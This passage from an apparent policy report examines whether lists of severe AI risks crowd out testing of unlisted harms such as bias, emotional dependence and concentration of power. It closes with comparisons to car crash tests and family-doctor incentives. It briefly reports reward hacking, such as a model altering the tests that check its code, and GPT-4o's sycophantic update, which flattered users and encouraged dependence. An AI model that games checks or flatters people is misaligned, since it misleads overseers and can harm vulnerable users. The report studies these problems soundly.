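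In these cases, companies made most of the changes to the lists themselves. OpenAI dropped persuasion and downgraded nuclear weapons, and Google added manipulation. Whatever led a company to change its list could also have changed its testing directly. For example, an internal study might have convinced OpenAI both that persuasion tests were uninformative and that it should drop the category.

Outsiders imposed only two of the changes, the final EU Code and the repeal, and both were foreseeable. Manipulation had been in every public draft of the Code since November 2024, so a company could have started work many months before the rule was final. Donald Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order. Comparing tests just before and just after either change could therefore miss some of the effect.

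The responses to the Code are still useful evidence because several companies faced the same European list. Google ran a study with hundreds of people, xAI ran an automated game, and OpenAI said it preferred to monitor. If the list had determined how companies test, their methods should have been more alike. But each company now publishes a section on manipulation, and OpenAI's section is hard to explain without the Code. Google's long interest in the subject probably explains the quality of its tests better than the Code does.

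All this evidence comes from what companies publish, which may leave out some tests and make old ones look new. OpenAI may run manipulation tests that only regulators see. xAI may have run MakeMeSay for years and started calling it a test of harmful manipulation only when that became a standard heading.

These cases also don't show what happened to unlisted harms. None of the companies disclosed how many people worked on each risk, so outsiders can't tell whether Google hired new staff for its manipulation study or reassigned people from a project on bias.

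Manipulation is also unusual because companies disagreed about whether it was severe enough to track, and a rule can change behaviour most when a company is undecided. Listing cyber offence probably changed much less, since leading developers were already paying for harder cyber tests. Large-scale discrimination may be more like manipulation. If the EU drafters had kept it on the mandatory list, more companies would probably now publish a section on it, though some of those sections might be as thin as OpenAI's on manipulation.

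## What companies test and report outside the lists

Since 2023, when the first lists appeared, developers have published fewer or less detailed tests of some unlisted harms. This is consistent with lists displacing other testing, but part of the decline began before the lists existed, and Anthropic has meanwhile developed long assessments that no rule specifically requires.

### Seven social harms in developers' reports

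Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, made the first large study of what developers publish about harms the lists leave out. They gathered 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model, and 248 later sources such as academic papers and leaderboards, most of them by outsiders. They scored these on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. None of the current lists requires developers to assess any of the seven.

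A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Two-thirds of the release reports had no evaluation of bias, 83 per cent had none of privacy, and 92 per cent had nothing on labour. Developers covered sensitive content most often, but half of the reports left it out.

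The gap between developers' average score of 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64 makes developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues gave a developer a zero for every subject it left out, but scored outsiders only on the subjects they chose to study. An academic paper that thoroughly examines only bias therefore averages 3. A developer that publishes the same examination, and nothing on the other six subjects, averages 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43.

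For the question of displacement, the trend matters more than the gap. Before 2023, the data never cover more than seven models a quarter, and the averages range from 0 to 1.64. The later quarters are a little steadier:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 2023, second | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
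| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2023, fourth | 11 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

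The average score fell from 0.69 to 0.28 over the five quarters to June 2025, while company frameworks and drafts of the EU Code were spreading. In the next quarter it more than doubled, to 0.66, and the score for bias reached its highest level since early 2023. The final Code came out that same quarter, without discrimination on its mandatory list. If the Code had drawn developers' attention away from bias, the bias score should have fallen.

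The recovery may not mean much either, because the average depends heavily on which companies released models that quarter. Google's models averaged 1.30 over the whole period and xAI's scored 0. If three of the 11 models in the last quarter came from a company like Google instead of one like xAI, that alone would raise the average by about 0.35, nearly the whole increase.

Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported detailed results on bias for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. They saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These comparisons are the study's best evidence that large developers now publish less about some unlisted harms than they used to.

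### Publishing less and testing less

Reuel and colleagues scored only what developers made public. A company could spend months testing for bias, write one sentence about it and score 1, while another that ran a single benchmark and explained it well would score 3. A falling score may therefore mean that a company stopped testing, or that it published less about its tests.

Some results also come out well after launch. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, then published fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's large model appeared between six and 18 months after release. The quarterly series counts all of these as zeros because it covers only what developers published at launch.

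The study also has no data on whether testing for listed risks grew. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations by groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because those deal with subjects like biosecurity. To show that listed risks displaced other testing, a researcher would need to see tests for those risks grow while tests for bias shrank at the same company, preferably in the same team. Yacine Jernite, one of the study's advisers, had predicted in 2024 that named categories would leave other work short of resources, but the study does not attribute the decline to lists.

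### The reasons developers gave

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, and the rest came from non-profits, universities and a civil society group. The researchers found them through personal contacts and showed them charts of the decline before asking why it had happened, which may have prompted some to supply a reason. Even so, their answers are among the few public accounts of how developers decide what to report.

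One interviewee, who designs models at an American company, said the company considered bias "to a reasonable extent" but that in the current political climate it was "something we downplay". Another, at a Canadian company, said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Both were describing decisions about what to say in public, not a shortage of evaluators, and the remark about bias suggests that some of the work continued.

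Others pointed to missing methods. A university researcher said of biases that "there are no evals for them", because they depend so much on context. An evaluator at a French company described designing new tests as "incredibly time consuming", and someone at a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff. The last reason comes closest to the displacement argument, but the interviewee did not say that work on weapons or cyberattacks had taken the staff away.

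Companies tested more readily for sensitive content. Interviewees said that companies fear the embarrassment of a toxic reply and know roughly how to test for one. One said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate sensitive content very intensively. Developers also covered this subject most often in their reports, so fear of bad publicity can evidently keep companies testing for a harm that the rules don't list.

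The American model designer added that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This supports the view that lists cause companies to run tests they otherwise wouldn't. It also implies that a company with no commercial reason to test for a harm would not start just because a regulator dropped another risk from a list.

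In the published quotations, no interviewee says that tests for listed risks displace other tests. This is weak evidence against displacement, because the interviewers asked about time, legal risk, reputation and resources in general, but not about the lists.

### What public benchmarks measure

The largest count of benchmark questions seems at first to show the opposite problem. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked which of 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks tested for anything in the EU Code's appendix of risky capabilities and tendencies. They had a language model sort the questions into 22 categories, after confirming on a sample of 597 that it mostly agreed with human experts. A question could fall into several categories.

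| What the questions test for | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

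In the average benchmark, 62 per cent of the relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31 per cent for unreliability. Three capabilities central to the Code's loss-of-control risk had no questions. From these figures alone, developers would seem to be neglecting the listed risks in favour of unlisted ones.

The six benchmarks are weak evidence of how companies test for severe risks. The largest by far is MMLU, a collection of 115,700 questions modelled on school and professional exams. Prandi and colleagues counted most of these as tests for hallucination, reasoning that a model that gets a fact wrong has stated a falsehood. They acknowledged that this confuses not knowing a fact with making one up. BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, supplies 96 per cent of the questions on bias.

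Prandi and colleagues covered only six well-known public benchmarks, which leaves out specialised tests. They acknowledged that companies also use outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, often in confidence. Their own review of company documents showed OpenAI and Anthropic using tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which are not among the six. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 for self-replication in 2022, so the count of zero for that capability does not reflect what companies test.

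Counting questions is also a poor way to compare effort. A developer can run a model through thousands of multiple-choice questions in hours, but a simulated attack on a computer network, which would count as a single item, may take specialists weeks to build.

The figures are more useful as a record of what researchers measured when no rule told them what to measure. Five of the six benchmarks date from before 2023. Popular benchmarks mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, with one large project on bias and almost nothing on weapons, hacking or loss of control. Supporters of lists can fairly cite this as a sign that researchers need some encouragement to build public tests for severe risks.

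One reason developers gave was a lack of test methods. That can explain why they report so little about labour conditions, but it is less convincing for bias, because BBQ has been available since before the first lists and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it. A company that publishes nothing on bias could at least publish a BBQ score. The interviewee who said there were "no evals" may have meant that a general benchmark cannot predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular hiring system. That is true, but Meta used to report its results in detail despite the same limitation.

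### Tests that no rule requires

Anthropic's system cards provide the clearest cases of a company testing for something that no rule requires it to assess. In May 2025, two months before the final EU Code, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included the company's first assessment of model welfare, meaning the possibility that an AI model has experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. The EU Code comes closest to requiring such an assessment, because "non-human welfare" is one of the examples that developers must draw on when they search for further risks. That phrase could cover AI models as well as animals, but the developer makes the first judgement on whether such a risk is systemic, so the Code does not make a welfare assessment mandatory.

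Anthropic continued to assess model welfare in 2026. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) listed welfare investigations separately from the dangerous-capability tests that its own safety framework requires. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview drew on findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had 27 pages on welfare, compared with 16 on chemical and biological tests and 14 on cyber tests.

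For the September card, Anthropic interviewed the model repeatedly about its circumstances, recorded which tasks it chose, and looked for signs of distress during training and use. The company judged the results broadly similar to those for earlier models. Nobody knows whether such interviews measure anything real. The concern the model raised most often was that training might have produced its answers.

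Anthropic tests for model welfare even though it is about as hard to measure as anything in a system card, presumably because some of its staff think the question matters. This counts against the idea that companies neglect harms mainly because they can't measure them. Emotional dependence and discrimination are far easier to study, so when a company doesn't test for them, the difficulty of measurement is at most part of the reason.

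The May 2025 card also covers reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating on a task. A model that has to write working code might alter the tests that check the code. Anthropic covered reward hacking again in the February 2026 card, and for the September card it reviewed the model's training to look for cheating and lying.

Reward hacking is a less clear counterexample than welfare. The EU Code counts a model's misalignment with human intentions as a source of systemic risk, so Anthropic could use tests for cheating as evidence on loss of control. That risk had been in every draft of the Code since November 2024. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial motive, since customers who pay for working code don't want a model that fakes it. The tests would probably exist without any list, but they don't show a company spending money on testing that brings it no other benefit.

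The September card also covers more familiar unlisted harms. It has sections on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, child safety, political even-handedness and election integrity, and it reports results from BBQ, a test for social bias. Anthropic was therefore still publishing bias results 14 months after the final Code left discrimination off the mandatory list. Over the same period, it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which its framework had lacked in mid-2025. Anthropic thus took on a new listed subject without dropping these unlisted ones. It may have hired enough people to do both, and it might have done even more on bias without the Code.

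A company can cut back voluntary tests whenever it likes, which it can't do with required ones. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic ran what it called a "streamlined" welfare assessment for Claude Sonnet 5. That may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company had standing to object. All of these examples come from one developer with an unusual interest in the subject. They show that a company working under several lists can start testing for something new, but they are weak evidence of how many companies will.

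### Concentration of power

Concentration of power is the clearest case of a serious harm with hardly any published tests. AI could let a small group, such as a government faction or the leadership of an AI company, gain control that elections, courts or competitors can no longer check. A ruler who depends on thousands of officials and soldiers must keep them loyal, but might need far fewer of them if AI systems did their work.

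The EU Code gives concentration of power, like non-human welfare, as an example for developers to draw on. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card, which runs to over 200 pages, has no heading for it, though relevant tests could sit under other headings, such as election integrity or influence campaigns. Reuel and colleagues left the subject out of their count because it depends on how people deploy a model. The tendencies that Prandi and colleagues took from the Code include power-seeking, but that means a model acquiring power for itself, not helping a person acquire it.

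One reason for the gap is that much of the harm lies outside the model. An evaluator can't learn from questioning a chatbot who owns the data centres or whether a regulator can break up a dominant company. But some of the harm is testable. An evaluator could ask a model to help an official postpone an election unlawfully, or to list opponents to dismiss, and record how often it complies. This would cost little more than existing tests for harmful requests. It would be harder to test whether someone had trained a model to secretly favour its developer's interests.

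Developers also have a conflict of interest in reporting on concentration of power that they don't have with pathogens. An AI company has good reason to keep its model from helping a terrorist, but much less reason to publish evidence that its own success could give it, or its largest government customer, too much power.

Developers to whom the lists don't apply give the subject just as little attention. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks mentioned in about 460,000 model cards, which developers had posted on Hugging Face by July 2024, with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks. The vast majority of the cards came from individuals and small teams, far too small for any of the lists to apply to them. Centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits made up about 4 per cent of the risks in the frameworks, but no more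 than 0.3 per cent of those that developers mentioned.

Many of these models are small and do one narrow job, and the developer of a program that labels photographs has no reason to discuss the fall of democracies. The comparison is still useful because these developers had no mandatory tests for weapons or cyberattacks to distract them. Their silence is consistent with neglect, and it makes neglect the more likely explanation for silence at large companies too.

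### What explains the gaps

The decline in environmental reporting is the hardest to blame on lists, because it began before Executive Order 14110 existed. Reuel and colleagues date the decline to after the third quarter of 2023, which would fit the arrival of the order and the first company frameworks, but their averages had already fallen from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because the 2022 average is based on only four models.

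The kind of work involved is also evidence against displacement. If tests for listed risks were using up evaluators' time, reporting should have declined most on the subjects that need evaluators most. Reporting energy use takes little of a safety tester's time, because a company mainly has to release records about its hardware and data centres. Yet environmental impacts had almost vanished from developers' reports by late 2025, while scores for sensitive content, which does need testers, were higher than they had been for most of the period. Secrecy and fear of bad publicity fit this pattern much better than a shortage of staff.

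Risk reporting also declined where no list of named risks applied, so a list cannot explain that decline. Rao and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face model cards with a section on risks fell from 17 per cent in 2022 to 14 per cent in 2024. They suspected that many developers were adapting existing models and reusing the text of the original cards.

Displacement remains plausible for bias at the largest companies. Scores for bias dropped sharply in the second half of 2024, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that committed them to regular tests for severe risks. An interviewee said bias was "not a priority right now", which is compatible with a company moving people to other subjects. But the same person gave politics as the reason, and bias scores recovered in late 2025, when the pressure to test for listed risks was greater than ever. Displacement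 may have contributed to the fall, but the published record can be explained without it.

Developers seem to have neglected labour conditions and concentration of power even before the lists appeared. They had published almost nothing on either, so there was little work for the lists to displace. The lists could still have kept companies from starting such tests, but there is no sign that any company was about to start them.

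If politics, embarrassment and indifference account for most of the gaps, shortening the lists would do very little to encourage tests of bias or energy use. Requiring companies to report on those subjects would probably help, given what the American interviewee said about regulation, but the resulting sections might be as thin as OpenAI's on manipulation.

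## How chatbot flattery and emotional dependence came to be tested

In 2025, OpenAI began testing for chatbot flattery and users' emotional dependence on chatbots, two harms that none of the main lists of severe risks named. The company has described in unusual detail how this testing began, so the case gives some idea of what leads a developer to test for an unlisted harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

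On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

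OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained how the update had got through review. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to favour high-scoring ones. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new score and other changes had weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

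Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests of maths, coding and chat, and a trial with a small number of users. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch. These mostly concerned malicious users, but also covered some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Models that might be at the frontier were also tested for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its staff were researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of the launch process.

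Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the automated results looked good and the trial users liked it. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call". User approval is a poor test for flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. Customer demand leads companies to test for many faults, but in this case it made the fault harder to find.

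OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked, as critics of short risk lists would expect. But OpenAI did not say that work on cyberattacks or pathogens had taken up staff who might have tested for flattery, so neglect explains the weaker review at least as well as a diversion of staff does.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block launches over personality or reliability problems, even if it could measure them only roughly.

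### Warnings before the update

OpenAI had warned about dependence eight months before the failed update. In August 2024 it said that people might form "social relationships" with ChatGPT, "reducing their need for human interaction", as ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* reported a year later. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

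OpenAI also already had a written rule against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had "an entire section" on the subject. OpenAI had a stated goal and a research programme, but no flattery test that could stop a launch. It later said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been "a primary focus".

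### The lawsuits

Lawyers filed the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company in October 2024, over Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

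The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that spring, filed the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleged that ChatGPT had worked to displace the boy's ties to his family. According to the trade publication PPC Land, they also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing for the original GPT-4o into seven days.

By February 2026, a judge had grouped twelve suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers for the plaintiffs in seven of the suits argued that OpenAI had fostered dependence through its design choices, including human-like mannerisms, heightened flattery and a memory that stored intimate details. They also accused it of releasing the product without reasonable safety testing. Florida sued that June, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits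 in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight suits as mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also citing sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to build dependency. The families' cases were still undecided on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on them.

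*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, reports that legal filings in the Raine case presented OpenAI's own GPT-5 system card as proof of inadequate testing. This kind of legal risk might discourage a company from studying an unlisted harm. Yet OpenAI published its most detailed figures two months after the Raines sued. Staying silent may have offered it little protection once families were already in court.

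### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how often users show signs of distress or dependence. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* put 0.07 per cent of users at 560,000 people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The numbers of people below are calculated from that total.

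| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. Small detection errors can also distort the estimates, because the signs are so rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimate would be about 1,630, more than twice the true figure.

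The figures also do not show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and many of these users would therefore have been in distress anyway.

With help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI also wrote guidelines for good and bad answers and built sets of over 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of answers that followed the guidelines rose from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance, from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and self-harm.

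Clinicians found that the October model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on emotional reliance (in a sample of 507 responses), 39 per cent fewer in other mental-health conversations (677) and 52 per cent fewer on self-harm (630). The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a score of 97 per cent shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines closely, not that nearly every clinician would approve of its answers. The tests also examine only what the model writes, not whether its users become lonelier.

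In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

### Testing in late 2026

OpenAI has since made these tests harder. In the tests for its system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), simulated users pressured the model over long conversations, and OpenAI graded every reply instead of only the last. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policies in 96.1 per cent of replies on emotional reliance, 98.1 per cent on mental health and 90.1 per cent on self-harm.

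The self-harm score was significantly worse than the previous model's 96.7 per cent, as the share of bad replies in these deliberately difficult conversations had tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. In 2025 it had promised to block launches over behavioural problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The 2026 trials checked for harmful replies as well as what users liked, so they are better evidence than the GPT-4o trial. But OpenAI itself decided how bad a result had to be to stop the launch.

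The August card also contained OpenAI's first separate tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories.

Other developers don't necessarily test for the same things. Anthropic has published results on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the mental-health section of one of its recent system cards has no heading for emotional dependence.

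Outsiders know much less than the companies do. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* said in April 2026 that there was "little clarity" about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, or how they affect users' beliefs and mental health. An outside evaluator can hold long test conversations with a public chatbot, but can't count how many real users show signs of dependence, because only the company has their conversations.

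### Chatbot laws

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which can simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that only the state attorney general can enforce New York's law, while people harmed by a breach of California's can sue. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026 but named only eleven.

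The newer laws come closer to naming dependence as a harm. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that California focused on disclosures and referring suicidal users to crisis services, while Oregon and Washington also regulate design features that keep people talking. From January 2027, Washington will restrict "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including building romantic bonds, according to the privacy association IAPP.

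These rules mostly govern how a chatbot behaves, while the frontier lists tell developers what to assess. A company may still want to test its chatbot for romantic role-play to make sure it complies. But it can display a required notice or crisis hotline without learning whether its users are becoming dependent.

### What led to the tests

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI warns of dependence on ChatGPT | Research |
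| October 2024 | First wrongful-death suit against Character.AI | Court |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Scandal |
| May 2025 | OpenAI promises launch tests for sycophancy | Testing |
| July 2025 | Final EU Code mentions public mental health | Rule |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Court |
| October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard tests | Testing |
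| November 2025 | New York's companion law takes effect | Rule |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its first under-18 tests | Testing |

The scandal clearly led to the sycophancy tests, which OpenAI promised within a week of the failed release. In the multitask model, the scandal corresponds to an increase in w₂, the gain from testing unlisted harms.

OpenAI took longer to add emotional reliance to its standard tests. It did so fourteen months after its own warning, six months after the scandal and two months after the Raine suit. The suit may have sped up the work but didn't start it, since OpenAI was already trying to build better benchmarks for distress when it launched GPT-5 earlier that August, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The research also contributed, since the October guidelines built on it, but for eight months it had not been enough to change how OpenAI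 launched models.

Rules probably had little to do with either decision. Public mental health is an example to consider in the EU Code, not one of its four specified systemic risks, and it entered the Code only after the GPT-4o episode. No state law on companion chatbots was in force when OpenAI made its October decision, although New York's was days from taking effect and California's governor had just signed SB 243. Legislation is more likely to have prompted the under-18 tests, because they came five months after Washington's law and cover some of the same conduct. But the lawsuits could also have prompted them, since many concern teenagers, and OpenAI attributes the tests to its own Model Spec.

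### Whether a longer list would have helped

A harm that was on no list reached hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI tested for it properly only after a public failure. This seems to support longer lists, but OpenAI knew about the problem and may have lacked a good way to measure it. If so, a legal duty to test for emotional dependence in 2024 might have produced a weak test and a reassuring score.

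This explanation is fairly convincing for dependence. The signs are rare, they may emerge only over long conversations, and even clinicians often disagree about the right reply. When the EU Code required an assessment of manipulation, which is also hard to measure, OpenAI published one short paragraph with no risk tiers.

It is much less convincing for flattery. OpenAI had already described the behaviour it didn't want, and its testers noticed something wrong just by talking to the model. Even a crude test that gave the model bad plans and counted how often it praised them could well have caught the problem in the April update. A list that named sycophancy might have prevented that release. A broader entry on manipulation probably would not have, because the Code defines manipulation as "strategic distortion" and OpenAI never intended the model to flatter people.

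Measurement also improved quickly once OpenAI made it a priority. Soon after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI reported that the model gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, and by October it had the new test sets. Some of the delay since August 2024 was therefore due to OpenAI's priorities, and a duty to test might have shortened it.

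## Evidence from cars, clinics and schools on whether unlisted items suffer

Outsiders can't measure how much time AI companies spend on each risk. Researchers have better data on carmakers, family doctors and schoolteachers, whom insurers or governments judged on some tasks but not others. Crash tests, patient records and teacher surveys covered both kinds of task, so they show what happened to the tasks that were left out.

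### The passenger side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, crashes new cars into barriers and publishes ratings. By 2012 almost every model did well in its "moderate overlap" test, in which the barrier hits 40 per cent of the car's width. But drivers of these well-rated cars were still dying in crashes that hit only a front corner, for instance against a tree. Such crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*. So that year IIHS added a "small overlap" test, in which the barrier hits 25 per cent of the width at 40 mph. It tested only the driver's side, because cars always have a driver but often no passenger.

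Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". Drivers of good-rated vehicles are 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones.

In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side, which nobody rated. They then compared each vehicle's two sides.

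| Model | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Similar |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable | Similar |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable | Looked the same but crumpled much further |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal | Looked the same but crumpled much further |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal | Visibly different; crumpled up to 10 inches further |
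| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor | Visibly different; crumpled up to 13 inches further |

Toyota and Nissan had visibly reinforced only the driver's side of these models. IIHS thought Subaru and Mazda had probably done the same with stronger or thicker metal, a difference inspectors can't see. In the passenger-side crash, the RAV4's door came open, and the pillar holding the Rogue's door hinges tore off.

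Seven vehicles is a small sample, and cars picked for a good result on one side are likely to do slightly worse on the other by chance. IIHS accepted that chance could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 13 inches.

The engineers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of two models, one of them the RAV4, and both did well. Mueller attributed this to carmakers selling the same designs in countries where the driver sits on the right and the moderate test is run on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides against it. AI rules can have a similar effect when one jurisdiction lists a risk that another omits, as Europe does with manipulation, because a developer that sells in both has to assess it.

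The crash tests don't show that the passenger side became weaker after 2012, because IIHS had no earlier passenger-side results to compare. Carmakers most likely left that side as it was. That would be neglect rather than displacement, since a passenger in the 2015 RAV4 was probably no worse off than if the driver's test had never existed. One carmaker, quoted in *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection, may add new test*, said it had strengthened the driver's side immediately "rather than waiting to re-engineer" both sides. IIHS's chief research officer said the institute had encouraged this as a short-term measure.

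The Hyundai Tucson shows how testing one side of a car can improve both. The previous version earned a poor rating in the driver-side test. Hyundai then redesigned the whole vehicle, and the new version protected both occupants well, although only the driver's side counted towards a rating. Adding metal to one side of an existing car is quicker and cheaper than strengthening both, but this advantage mostly disappears when engineers are designing a new structure anyway.

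IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award for 2018 models. Ten midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round (The Auto Channel, *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars*, 2017), and none of the cars tested had a poor or marginal structure (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*).

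These results suggest that listing the passenger side worked, but the car models were mostly different from the seven in the 2016 study. Some of the improvement may also have come before the ratings, because IIHS had already published the gap. IIHS's president said in Consumer Reports' *15 cars earn 2018 IIHS Top Safety Pick Plus rating* that manufacturers had taken the problem seriously since the institute first exposed it. Carmakers had also known since June 2016 that IIHS was considering a passenger rating.

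### Paid and unpaid work in British clinics

In April 2004 the UK began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets, under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. As much as a quarter of their income depended on 146 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recent blood-pressure reading. The designers chose a wide range of indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few tasks.

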